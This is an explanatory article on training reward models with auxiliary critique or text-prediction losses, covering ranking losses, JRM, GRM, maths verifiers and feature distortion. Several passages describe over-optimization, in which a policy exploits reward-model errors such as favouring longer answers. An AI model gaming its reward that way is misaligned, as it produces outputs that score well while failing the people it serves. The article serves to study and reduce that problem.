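# Critique generation as a training-only auxiliary loss for scalar reward models

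## Reward models, critiques and auxiliary losses

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number for how good the response is. Developers need this number because most of what people want from a chatbot or an image editor cannot be checked automatically. Nobody can write a program that recognizes a helpful answer, but people can compare two answers and pick the better one. A reward model learns from thousands of these picks, and developers then use its scores to select another model's outputs or to train that model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of turning a raw language model into an assistant, uses reward models in this way.

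Some researchers train a reward model to generate text as well as score responses. The text may be the response itself or a critique of it. After training, they stop using the text generator and use only the scoring part. They claim that the extra task improves the scores.

### From language model to reward model

The starting point is a pretrained language model, a network trained on a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Its layers, together called the backbone, turn each input token into a list of numbers, the hidden state, which depends on that token and all the tokens before it. A small output layer, the language-model head, converts a hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

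To build a reward model, developers set aside the language-model head and attach a scalar head, which turns a hidden state into a single number. Lambert describes the usual method in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF. The backbone processes the prompt and response together, and a linear layer with one output converts the last layer's hidden state at the final token into a score. If that hidden state has 4,096 entries, the linear layer has 4,096 weights and one bias term, while the backbone has billions of parameters. The head can do little more than weigh what the backbone computes, so anything that changes the hidden states during training can change the score.

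In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a study of summaries of Reddit posts, the scalar head starts from random weights on a backbone already trained to write summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, also describes adding a scalar head, in this case to a backbone trained on human demonstrations.

### Training on pairs

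Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk. Response A is "About six minutes, then cool it under cold water." Response B is "Ten minutes will give you a soft, runny yolk." A labeler prefers A. Partway through training, the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4.

The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns the two scores into a probability that a judge prefers A:

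P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The gap here is 0.8, which gives a probability of 0.69. The ranking loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the labeler's choice, so the loss for this pair is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the labeler had chosen B, the probability would have been 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which widens the gap in favor of the labeler's choice. At scores of 3.2 and 0.4, the loss falls to 0.06.

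The pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4, so a single score is meaningless without a chosen zero point. "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" (InstructGPT) shifts the scores so that the human demonstrations average zero.

A pair also teaches very little, because the label records that A beat B but not why, such as that ten minutes is too long. If better answers in the training data also happen to be longer, the network can lower its loss by rewarding length, and something like this does happen. For the Reddit study, labelers made small edits to improve summaries. Where the edit shortened the summary, human judges preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, and the largest reward model in that test preferred it only 62.6% of the time. In *Joint Reward Modeling*,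 Yang, Long and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in reward models for edited images, which they say can rely on local visual patterns because the ranking loss mostly constrains the final order.

The usual measure of a reward model is its accuracy on held-out pairs, the share in which the preferred response gets the higher score. Random guessing gets 50%, and the ceiling is well below 100% because people disagree. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and its reward models matched the choices of labelers they weren't trained on 69.6% of the time. On the Reddit summaries, doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 points, and doubling the size of the network raised it by about 1.8. Those figures come from one task and from models that are small by today's standards, but as a rough guide, an extra loss that adds three points would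 improve accuracy more than doubling the data twice.

### What the score is for, and why it has to be cheap

In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n responses to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The language model itself does not change. In reinforcement learning, the language model (called the policy) writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

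Both uses call the reward model many times. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the compute for scoring in reinforcement learning as the product of the number of updates, the prompts per update, the responses per prompt and the compute per score. A hypothetical run of ordinary size, with 1,000 updates, 256 prompts per update and eight responses per prompt, would need just over two million scores.

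A scalar reward model needs one pass through the network for each score, while a model that writes out its reasoning first has to generate hundreds or thousands of tokens. In *Think Twice*, Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) timed both kinds on the same pair of GPUs. A scalar model with 7 billion parameters took 0.015 seconds per instance, and their own 8-billion-parameter model, which writes two rounds of analysis, took 9.5 seconds. At those speeds, scoring two million instances one at a time would take about eight and a half hours with the scalar model and about 225 days with theirs. Real systems work in batches and in parallel, which shortens both times. The gap is also not always this wide. The comparisons that Liu and colleagues collected range from a factor of five in controlled settings to about 1,100, though the top figure counts generated tokens, not seconds.

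Jiao and colleagues argue that the delay doesn't rule out their model. Many training systems now run scoring and policy updates separately, so a slow reward model need not hold up training, and a fast but noisy reward can destabilize it. This is a fair response to the delay but a weaker one to the cost, since the GPU time must still be paid for. A loss that improves the scalar model during training without making each score more expensive is attractive for that reason.

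### Over-optimization

Selecting for a high score also selects for the reward model's mistakes. This causes over-optimization, in which the policy's score on the reward model keeps rising while its true quality stalls or falls. The Reddit study found an early case by optimizing policies against the reward model to different degrees and asking people to compare their summaries with human-written ones. Mild optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

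Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, turned this into a measurement. Human labels would have cost too much, so they let one large reward model stand in for human judgment (the "gold" model) and trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then optimized policies against a small model and tracked the gold score, which rose, peaked and fell under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. For best-of-n, the gain in gold score follows

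gain = d × (a − b × d)

where a and b are constants fitted to each reward model, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimized policy's distribution of responses has moved from the original one. The gain peaks at d = a/2b, and past d = a/b the policy is worse than when it started. The formula deserves some trust because Gao and colleagues settled on it using data up to n = 1,000 and then found that it held at n = 60,000.

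More preference data pushes the peak further out, but slowly. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ignoring constants, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 would raise the gain by about 12%. The theory covers only learning from comparisons, so it doesn't limit a reward model that also learns from written critiques, which might raise the gain faster than more comparisons would.

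Accuracy on preference pairs doesn't settle whether a critique loss improves a policy optimized against the reward model. Liu and colleagues cite a comparison in which accuracy on RewardBench, a popular set of preference pairs, had a correlation of between −0.4 and 0.4 with how well the same reward models did at best-of-n. A critique loss may therefore raise benchmark accuracy without improving the policy. Testing this requires optimizing against the reward model and checking the results by other means.

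### Critiques and where they enter

A critique is a written evaluation of what is good or bad about a particular response. For the egg answer B, a critique might read: "Short and direct, but ten minutes sets the yolk hard. Six would leave it soft." The preference label contained none of this information. The sentence "The response gives a boiling time for an egg" is true of B, but it is a description rather than a critique because it doesn't evaluate the response.

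A critique can be an input to the reward model. Another model or a person writes the critique, and the reward model takes it with the prompt and response and returns a number. The score can then draw on information that the reward model would not have extracted from the response alone, but every response needs a critique before it can be scored. The reward model in *ReasonEdit* (2026), a system for judging edited images, takes the original image, the edited image, the instruction and a critique. However, it rates the critique's logic, accuracy and usefulness rather than the edited image.

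The reward model can also write the critique itself before giving its score, a pattern that Jiao and colleagues call "explain-then-score". *EditScore* (2025), another judge of image edits, generates its reasoning and then a score in one output. The critique can influence the score, but writing it adds computation every time the model scores.

Yang and colleagues use critiques only during training. They had GPT-5 write critiques for 200,000 training samples of image edits, then trained a network with two heads on one backbone. The scalar head learns to rank the edits, and the language-model head learns to predict the critique token by token. When the network scores an edit, only the backbone and the scalar head produce the score. In a network that processes text from left to right, later text cannot alter an earlier hidden state. So if the scalar head takes its input from the end of the response,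 the score is the same whether or not a critique follows.

If critiques are used only in training, the reward model can score a response without a critique from a person or a model. Having two heads does not distinguish this use from the others. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward models, classes models with one head for a score and another for a critique as "semi-scalar", and many readers would put Yang and colleagues' model in that category.

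### Auxiliary losses

An auxiliary loss is a second training objective that developers add to the main one because they expect it to leave the network better at the main task, or at least to stop it getting worse at something else. For a reward model with training-only critiques, the main objective is the ranking loss. The auxiliary one is the text loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the language-model head gives to each correct next token of the critique. A single number, the text weight α, sets the mix:

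total loss = (1 − α) × ranking loss + α × text loss

With α = 0 the text loss drops out, leaving the ranking-only baseline against which any gain has to be measured. Yang and colleagues use α = 0.7, but the text loss can make up a larger share of the total than that weight suggests. The egg pair has a ranking loss of 0.37. If its text loss averages 2.0 per token, then at α = 0.7 the ranking term contributes 0.11 to the total loss and the text term contributes 1.4, which is over 90% of the total.

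Adding a loss on text is an older idea than training-only critiques. Lambert notes that an early maths verifier learned to predict text alongside its correctness scores, and that the practice did not become the default. InstructGPT used a text loss on a policy. Reinforcement learning had made the policy worse at some standard language tasks, so to repair this damage the researchers added a term that rewarded it for predicting ordinary text from its pretraining data. That text contained no judgments of the policy's responses. The parallel is loose, because a policy still has to write when people use it and a scalar reward model does not, but the example shows that a text loss can serve a purpose even when the text contains no evaluation.

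Generating critiques only during training might improve a reward model's scores because their content teaches the backbone what makes a particular response good. Or it might help only because predicting any text keeps the hidden states from degrading, in which case the response itself, a plain description or a critique of something else would work as well.

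## How a loss on text can change a scalar score

The scalar head and the language-model head are both attached to the backbone, and neither takes input from the other. Training the language-model head to write "ten minutes sets the yolk hard" therefore changes the score only if it also changes the hidden state that the scalar head uses. Whether the content of a critique matters, or any text would do, depends on how the text loss changes that hidden state.

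### The path through the backbone

Ignoring the bias term, the score is w · h, the sum of each entry of the hidden state h multiplied by the matching weight in the scalar head w. Training computes a gradient for each loss, which measures how a small change in each weight would change that loss, and then moves the weights in the direction that lowers it. The ranking loss has gradients for w and the backbone, while the text loss has gradients for the language-model head and the backbone. The text loss has zero gradient for w because w isn't used to calculate the probability of a word.

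A text loss can help only if the backbone is trainable. With a frozen backbone, h is the same at every value of α, and the scalar head learns from the ranking loss alone. Raising α then only shrinks the head's gradient, which is scaled by 1 − α, and this may slow the head's training.

The hidden state matters so much because a scalar head generalizes through it. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, worked out how one training step on a preference pair changes the score of a response outside the training data. With a frozen backbone,

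change in score = η × (1 − P) × h_new · (h_preferred − h_rejected)

where η is the learning rate and P is the probability that the model currently gives to the labeler's choice. For the egg pair P is 0.69, so the middle factor is 0.31. The new response gains if its hidden state lines up better with answer A's than with answer B's. Suppose it is about boiling potatoes. If the hidden states register whether a cooking time is right, the egg pair raises the score of potato answers with the right time. If they mostly register that A mentions cold water, it raises the score of answers that mention cold water.

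Most developers also train the backbone, which adds terms to the formula that depend on the network's architecture and are hard to interpret. Razin and colleagues trained everything in their experiments and found that the predictions still held. In one test, they trained models on four ways of agreeing with a statement and four ways of disagreeing, then checked them on paraphrases. The scalar reward models ranked every paraphrased pair correctly, while models that derive the reward from the probability of the response's tokens got about 2% right. The hidden states evidently carried meaning beyond the particular words. But agreement is easy to detect, and on ordinary chat data the scalar models did lose accuracy when the responses were paraphrased.

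### Where the score sits relative to the text

A hidden state contains no information from later tokens, so the text loss for each token uses the prediction made from the hidden state one position earlier. The order of the sequence therefore determines which hidden states the text loss affects directly.

Suppose the sequence is ordered prompt, response, critique, and the scalar head computes the score from the hidden state of the last response token. The model also uses that hidden state to predict the first token of the critique, so the text loss on that token directly affects the vector that produces the score. Later critique tokens affect it less directly. The hidden states that predict them draw on what the backbone's lower layers computed at the end of the response, so the text loss trains those layers to store information there that helps predict the rest of the critique.

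The path is different when the text target is the response itself. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding et al., 2024) trains a reward model this way, called GRM (Generalizable Reward Model). Its text loss covers the tokens of the preferred response, and the states that predict those tokens all come before the last token's state. If the scalar head uses the last token's state, the text loss sends no gradient through that state, so it can change the score only by changing the backbone's weights, which all positions share. The same is true of a loss on text in a separate sequence, such as a page from the pretraining data.

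JRM (Joint Reward Modeling, Yankai Yang et al.), an image-editing reward model trained on critiques, computes its score from a special token at the end of the input. The JRM paper does not specify where the critique goes in training, but it presumably follows this token, because otherwise the score would depend on text that is missing when the model is in use. The text loss would then act directly on the scoring state, and a given amount of text might change the score more in JRM than in GRM (Rui Yang et al.).

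### What the text weight really weighs

Some papers weight the two losses by 1 − α and α, and others leave the ranking loss alone and multiply the text loss by a constant λ. Dividing the total loss by 1 − α converts one into the other:

λ = α / (1 − α) and α = λ / (1 + λ)

JRM's α of 0.7 corresponds to a λ of about 2.3. λ rises faster as α approaches 1, so raising α from 0.7 to 0.9 increases λ from 2.3 to 9. Converting α to λ also drops an overall factor of 1 − α from the loss, which shrinks every step under plain gradient descent. Adam and similar optimizers, including the one used to train JRM, divide each update by the recent size of the gradient, so a constant factor mostly cancels out.

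Whether the text loss sums or averages over tokens can matter far more than α. For a 100-token critique, the sum is 100 times the average. JRM's formula uses a sum, but training libraries usually average and published formulas often omit that detail, so JRM's α of 0.7 could apply to a sum or an average.

GRM uses its own formula for the text loss, −log σ(β × log p), where p is the probability of the whole preferred response, σ is the function that turns a score gap into a probability in the Bradley-Terry model, and β is 0.1. Because p is tiny for any response of ordinary length, the result is close to a tenth of the summed loss. The table applies these rules to the illustrative egg pair, which has a ranking loss of 0.37, and a 100-token text with a loss of 2.0 per token.

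| Text loss | α | Ranking term | Text term | Text term ÷ ranking term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over tokens | 0.7 | 0.11 | 1.4 | 13 |
| Sum over tokens (JRM as written) | 0.7 | 0.11 | 140 | 1,260 |
| GRM's formula | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Average over tokens | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

These ratios compare the sizes of losses, but training depends on gradients, so they are only a rough guide. They do show that α values from two papers aren't comparable without knowing how each paper computes its text loss. Yang and colleagues found this within GRM when they replaced their formula with the ordinary summed loss. An α of 0.001 then worked about as well as 0.01 had before, which is the factor of ten that the arithmetic predicts. With 40,000 training pairs, the ordinary loss reached 80.7% at α = 0.001 on HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but only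 72.4% at 0.005.

Summing the loss over tokens can also distort a comparison between kinds of text. In one of JRM's controls, GPT-5 wrote short neutral captions in place of detailed critiques. Under a summed loss, a 30-token caption gets less than a third of the weight of a 100-token critique, so captions could do worse just because they are shorter.

### Conflict and cost

The backbone's weights move according to a mixture of the two gradients, and the two may disagree. Write g_R for the ranking gradient and g_T for the text gradient. After a small step of plain gradient descent,

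change in ranking loss ≈ −η × [(1 − α) × |g_R|² + α × g_R · g_T]

The gradients conflict when g_R · g_T is negative, so a step that lowers the text loss raises the ranking loss. Whether a step on the combined loss still lowers the ranking loss then depends on the text weight α. Suppose g_R has length 1, g_T has length 2, and the angle between them is 120 degrees, so g_R · g_T = −1. At α = 0.3, the bracket (1 − α)|g_R|² + α g_R · g_T is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the ranking loss falls. At α = 0.7, it is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and the ranking loss rises.

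JRM's training curves are some evidence that serious conflict was rare there, since the ranking loss fell faster and more steadily with the text loss than without it. Yang and colleagues also plot the size of the combined gradient, which starts larger at high α and settles within the first epoch, but they did not measure the angle between the two gradients. In GRM, accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of prompt is worse at α = 0.1 than at smaller positive values. Conflict would explain that, but so would training the backbone too much on text and too little on preferences.

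A text loss adds work only during training. For every token of the target, the language-model head computes one number per vocabulary entry, so a 100-token critique with a vocabulary of 150,000 entries would require 15 million numbers per response. The critique also lengthens the sequence that the backbone has to process. Some text losses need more memory as well. One version of GRM uses the loss from direct preference optimization, which compares the model's probability for each response with the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. Because that copy takes up so much memory, Yang and colleagues also built a version without it, and they settled on the loss over preferred responses as the most stable and least resource-intensive. The training data already contain the text for that loss, whereas JRM needed GPT-5 to write its critiques first.

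### A surface cue and a quality feature

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the hidden state has two entries, one for a surface cue (the answer's length) and one for quality (its factual accuracy). In every training pair, the preferred answer is both longer and more accurate. The backbone encodes length strongly and accuracy weakly, so the preferred answer's length entry is 2 higher than the rejected answer's, and its accuracy entry is 0.2 higher.

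The scalar head starts from zero and trains on the ranking loss. Each step changes a weight in proportion to the gap between the two answers in that entry, so the length weight grows ten times as fast as the accuracy weight. When the length weight is 1 and the accuracy weight is 0.1, the preferred answer scores 2.02 higher. The model then gives the labeler's choice a probability P of 0.88, and the ranking loss is 0.12. The gradient is proportional to 1 − P, which has fallen from 0.5 to 0.12, so further training on this loss does little to improve the network's weak signal for accuracy.

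When the accurate answer is the shorter one, the gaps are −2 in length and 0.2 in accuracy, so the accurate answer scores 1.98 lower and the model gives it a probability of 0.12. Held-out pairs from the original data would not reveal this error, because the longer answer is better there too, but a policy optimized against the score would soon learn to exploit it.

Suppose instead that a text loss has changed the backbone so that the accuracy gap is 2.5, while the length gap is still 2. Training the head to about the same fit gives weights of 0.4 for length and 0.5 for accuracy. The score gap on the training pairs is 2.05, about the same as before. On the reversed pair, the accurate answer scores 0.45 higher, so the model prefers it with probability 0.61.

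This arithmetic is the same however the gap for accuracy reached 2.5. Critiques may have taught the backbone to represent accuracy, or the pretrained backbone may have already represented it and the text loss only kept the ranking loss from weakening that representation. A text loss could also backfire, since critiques that repeatedly mention length would strengthen the length cue.

### Feature distortion

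Research outside reward modeling supports the idea that fine-tuning can degrade pretrained features. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of adapting a pretrained image network to a new task. Linear probing freezes the backbone and trains only a new head. Fine-tuning trains both, starting from a head with random or zero weights.

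A small example with illustrative numbers shows what can go wrong. The input has two entries, x₁ and x₂, and the right answer is x₁ + x₂. Pretraining has produced a good feature, 0.7x₁ + 0.7x₂, and the head multiplies that feature by one number. x₂ is zero in all of the training data.

Linear probing learns a multiplier of 1.43 and gets the right answer for all inputs, including those with a nonzero x₂. Fine-tuning from a multiplier of 0.5 initially gives answers that are too small, and corrects them by raising both the multiplier and the feature's weight on x₁. It can't change the feature's weight on x₂, because x₂ is always zero in the training data. Training ends with a multiplier of 0.94 and a feature of 1.06x₁ + 0.7x₂, which gives x₁ + 0.66x₂. This fits the training data perfectly, but the contribution of x₂ is a third too small. Kumar and colleagues use the term distortion for this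 effect, in which the features change for inputs like the training data but not for others, and the head fits only the changed features.

They proved a general version for two-layer linear networks. If the pretrained features are good enough, the error on inputs outside the span of the training data stays above a positive floor throughout fine-tuning, so stopping early does not help. The floor is higher when the initial head is further from the right one.

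They then tested real image classifiers on ten shifts, such as from sketches to photographs of the same objects. Fine-tuning had higher average accuracy than linear probing on data like the training data (85.1% against 82.9%) but lower accuracy on the shifted data (59.3% against 66.2%). Linear probing did better on eight of the ten shifts and worse on the two whose test images most closely resembled the training set, as the theory predicts. The direct evidence of distortion is weaker. On one dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar inputs only slightly farther than those of shifted inputs, with average distances of 0.0188 and 0.0167, though the difference is in the predicted direction.

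The remedy is to train the head first, with the backbone frozen, and then fine-tune everything. In the small example, fine-tuning then starts with the multiplier at 1.43, where the error is already zero, so nothing changes. On the real datasets, this two-step training reached 85.7% accuracy on familiar data and 68.9% on shifted data, better than head training or full fine-tuning alone.

A reward model may suffer the same damage, because its scalar head starts from random weights on a pretrained backbone. GRM's text loss is meant to limit how far the ranking loss can change the hidden states, since the language-model head needs them to keep predicting words. To check whether distortion occurs with preference data, Yang and colleagues compared an ordinary fine-tuned reward model with one whose backbone they froze, at three training-set sizes. All the figures come from a 2-billion-parameter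 backbone. The prompts and responses in HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench, a set of human judgments of chatbot answers, differ from those in the training data.

| Training pairs | HHH-Alignment, frozen | HHH-Alignment, fine-tuned | MT-Bench, frozen | MT-Bench, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 68.8% | 65.1% | 67.6% | 67.7% |
| 40,000 | 68.6% | 70.3% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| 400,000 | 66.4% | 73.4% | 69.5% | 71.2% |

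The frozen backbone is more accurate than the fine-tuned one only with 8,000 pairs, and only on HHH-Alignment. With more data, fine-tuning is better on both tests. This is weak support for the idea that distortion is the main problem in reward models, at least at the dataset sizes developers normally use. Fine-tuning can still distort the backbone while improving it in other ways, because final accuracy measures only the net effect. The experiments also used LoRA, which adapts the backbone through small added matrices, and full fine-tuning might distort it more.

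Training the scalar head first and the backbone second would be a clearer test, since it is designed to prevent distortion and uses no loss on text. If it recovered most of GRM's advantage, distortion would be the likely explanation for the gap. GRM's comparisons include a frozen backbone, two altered ranking losses and an ensemble of three reward models, but not this two-stage training.

### Four explanations and their predictions

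Distortion gives one account of why a text loss might help: text of any kind preserves the pretrained features. It has three rivals.

The text may also describe the input. To write "the sky is now orange and the car is unchanged", the backbone has to represent what is in an edited image, and the scalar head can use that information even though the sentence doesn't evaluate the edit.

Training on critiques may also teach the backbone which details count for or against a response. A critique connects a particular detail with a verdict, as in "the sky matches the instruction, but the car has lost a wheel".

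Alternatively, the text may pass on extra judgments that could be expressed without words. For JRM's main critiques, GPT-5 was given each edit's assigned score out of four and told to justify it. A score of two, for instance, meant a badly botched target or a significantly corrupted background. The critique therefore conveys an absolute grade, which the ranking loss would discard. GPT-5 also detects things in the images that the smaller model may miss. A numerical score from the labelers or GPT-5 might have had the same effect.

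A label can shape a written rationale so strongly that the rationale adds little beyond the label. In *Biological Reasoning-Informed Regression for Interpretable Regulatory DNA Activity Prediction*, Duan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the measured activity of DNA sequences and told it to write explanations that ended in a matching conclusion. They warn that rationales in reward modeling can become after-the-fact stories only loosely connected to the score. They address this by making the score depend on the rationale, which a model with training-only critiques cannot do.

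The explanations predict different results when the training text changes. The table compares the expected improvement over the ranking-only baseline with the improvement from ordinary critiques.

| Change | Text preserves features | Text describes the input | Text evaluates | Text passes on extra judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response text as the target | Most of the gain | Some gain | Little gain | Little gain |
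| Neutral captions | Most of the gain | Most of the gain | Little gain | Little gain |
| Critiques shuffled among examples | Most of the gain, unless wrong text causes conflict | No gain, or harm | No gain, or harm | No gain, or harm |
| Critiques written without the score | Most of the gain | About as much as captions | Most of the gain | Less, if the score carried the gain; most of it, if the writer's own opinion did |
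| Far more preference pairs | Gain shrinks as distortion fades | No firm prediction | Gain lasts, since pairs give no reasons | Gain shrinks as pairs supply the judgments |

Some cells are less certain than others. Shuffled critiques are the weakest test of preservation. Because they are fluent text, they should preserve the pretrained features, but they also train the network to make specific claims unrelated to the image. If shuffling does harm, as it does in JRM, that harm could hide a real benefit from fluent text. A loss on ordinary pretraining text is a cleaner test because that text makes no claims about the response. Response text is ambiguous because predicting it both exercises the pretrained features and models what the score evaluates. GRM's gain from response text, which is larger with less preference data, fits preservation best but doesn't rule out description.

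Hiding the score from GPT-5 keeps the labeler's grade out of its critiques, but they can still reflect GPT-5's own judgment of the edit. Any remaining gain could therefore come from learning to evaluate in words or from learning GPT-5's judgment. Separating these explanations would require either critiques from a writer no more capable than the reward model or GPT-5's own numerical score without a critique. JRM's controls include neither.

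Several mechanisms could contribute to the gain at once. A caption might help partly by preserving features and partly by describing the image, and a critique might help further by evaluating the image.

### Share of gain

With several partial causes in play, the useful question about a control is how much of the full method's improvement it reproduces. The share of gain is

share of gain = (control − ranking-only baseline) / (full method − ranking-only baseline)

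If the baseline gets 70%, the full method 80% and a caption control 76%, the caption control achieves 6 of the full method's 10 points of gain, so the captions' share is 60%. A control that does worse than the baseline has a negative share. The shares of different controls need not add up to 100%, because the network can learn the same thing from two kinds of text.

A share of gain is unreliable when the full gain is small. If the baseline scores 70%, the full method 72% and a control 71%, the control's share of the gain is 50%, but a one-point error in the control's score would change that share to zero or 100%. Errors of that size are plausible when a reward model's accuracy can shift with its random initialization or the order of its training data. Yang and colleagues averaged JRM's benchmark scores over five evaluation seeds, which doesn't measure how much accuracy would vary if they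 retrained the reward model. JRM's gain is several points, so its shares are less sensitive to such errors than in this example, but small differences between two controls are still hard to interpret.

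## Maths verifiers trained to predict solution text

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained a network they call a verifier to judge solutions to school maths problems and also to predict the text of solutions. The verifier does the job of a reward model, but it learns from labels of right and wrong instead of preference pairs, so a correctness loss replaces the ranking loss. It does not generate text after training. Cobbe and colleagues also trained a verifier without the text task, and comparing the two tests the effect of a text loss that involves no critiques.

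### Choosing among 100 solutions

The problems come from GSM8K, a dataset that Cobbe and colleagues built for the purpose. Human writers wrote about 8,500 problems, 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of simple arithmetic and comes with a solution in ordinary language. In one, Jeff and Brad divide $100, and Jeff gets four times as much as Brad. The solution divides 100 by 5 to find Brad's $20, then multiplies by 4 to get Jeff's $80.

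Language models of the time often failed on such problems, because one slip ruins a solution and a model that writes from left to right can't go back to fix it. Cobbe and colleagues therefore had one model write many solutions and another choose among them:

1. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model, the generator, on the human-written solutions for two epochs (two passes through the data). Longer training made its solutions less varied.
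2. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, about 750,000 in all. A solution counted as correct if its final answer was right, even if the reasoning was flawed.
3. They trained a second model, the verifier, for one epoch to predict whether each of these solutions was correct.

For each test problem, the generator writes 100 solutions and the one the verifier scores highest becomes the answer, which is best-of-n selection with n = 100. On the problem about Jeff and Brad, the solution chosen with the 6-billion-parameter verifier gave Jeff $400, and the one chosen with the 175-billion-parameter verifier gave him $80.

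Over the whole test set, a 6-billion-parameter generator and verifier solved slightly more problems than a 175-billion-parameter model that wrote one solution to each. With the smaller models, choosing from more solutions raised accuracy up to about 400 solutions and then began to lower it. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this over-optimization to wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

### One output layer for two tasks

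The verifier is a complete language model, whose output layer computes a logit (a raw score, before conversion to a probability) for every token in the vocabulary. Cobbe and colleagues reserved one special token for judging correctness:

score = gain × (logit of the reserved token) + bias

The gain and bias are two learned numbers, and the other logits continue to predict text. A logit is a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries, so the reserved token's weights act as a scalar head. Cobbe and colleagues don't specify whether the calculation of word probabilities includes the reserved token. If it does, the text loss pushes that token's logit down and so changes the scoring weights directly, which would not happen with a separate head.

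The verifier scores a solution after every token. It is trained with a squared-error loss towards a target of 1 at every token of a correct solution and 0 at every token of an incorrect one. Verifiers that scored only the complete solution learned faster at first but soon overfitted. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that scoring every token makes the network judge the reasoning instead of memorizing the final answer.

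The text loss uses the human-written solutions. Cobbe and colleagues mixed "language data" and "verifier data" in equal amounts, and since there are 100 generated solutions for each human one, the network trains on each human solution 100 times per epoch. They added the two losses without weighting them, which corresponds to λ = 1, or α = 0.5. A verifier that gives every token a score of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25. The text loss is also 0.25 per token when the network gives each correct next token a probability of 78%, so if both losses are averages, neither is necessarily much larger than the other.

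The later *V-STaR* paper (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes the text loss as applying to the generated solutions, which would include the wrong ones. The original appendix contradicts this, because it describes repeating the original training examples 100 times to match the number of generated solutions. The human solutions in those examples are separate sequences from the ones the verifier judges, so a loss on them affects the score only through the shared weights.

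### What the text loss added

Cobbe and colleagues call including the text loss "a strict improvement", although they consider both versions reasonable choices. They plot the comparison, but their discussion doesn't state the size of the gap or of the verifier, so this is weak evidence of how much a text loss helps. The type of test does strengthen the evidence, because the paper generally rates verifiers by the share of problems solved after choosing from 100 solutions. This puts the score under some optimization pressure and checks the outcome against known answers.

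Their explanation is that a verifier which better understands the language of solutions should be better at telling good ones from bad. They give almost the same reason for why a verifier did slightly better when it started from the generator's weights than from the original pretrained model's.

Verifiers were initialized from the generator by default, so the one without a text loss had presumably already spent two epochs learning to write these solutions. The text loss must then help for some reason other than first exposure to them. The network could have learned more from the 100 repetitions, or the text loss could have stopped the correctness loss from degrading what the generator had learned. The second explanation seems more likely, because nearly memorized text produces only a weak gradient until another loss disturbs the features that predict it.

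The human solutions don't evaluate anything, so critique content can't explain the improvement. But they contain information that the labels lack. The label only marks a $400 answer as wrong, while the human solution gives the right answer and the steps that lead to it. Of the four rival explanations, feature preservation fits this case best, but the verifier may also have learned some maths from the solutions. Adding a text loss on unrelated pretraining text would help to separate these two explanations, and Cobbe and colleagues don't report that experiment.

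The text loss may also overlap with other protections against overfitting. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, brought verifiers that score only complete solutions to about the level of those that score every token, but did little for verifiers that already scored every token. The default settings had no dropout, so the text loss might have helped less if dropout had been used.

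Two later results count against the idea that a verifier needs to be good at writing solutions. Hosseini and colleagues trained verifiers with direct preference optimization and used the probability of a solution as its score. Within 2,000 updates, these verifiers became much better at choosing among 64 solutions but worse at solving problems themselves. Razin and colleagues proved that a reward model of this type can separate correct responses from incorrect ones even if training increases the probability it gives to correct responses by no more than a constant factor. For example, if the model wrote a correct solution once in a million attempts before training and the factor were four, it would succeed at most four times in a million afterwards. Neither result involves a scalar head, and a text loss can be useful even if it isn't necessary.

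### Which later verifiers kept it

In *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Gao and Wang (2023) kept the recipe almost unchanged. Their model scores unfinished solutions so that the generator can drop weak ones early. They initialized it from the generator and added an unweighted text loss, citing Cobbe and colleagues. Their 7-billion-parameter system solved 84.7% of the GSM8K test problems, but its scoring model was trained with the text loss, so this result doesn't isolate the loss's effect.

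*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) is the most informative later test. The verifier reads a problem, a solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and its score is the probability of "Yes". It was also trained to write correct solutions, with a λ of 1/4 on GSM8K, which worked well, and 1/3 on two word-manipulation tasks. Verifiers trained with λ = 0 did worse on every task, whether they answered immediately or wrote out a check first. Training on too much solution text also hurt performance.

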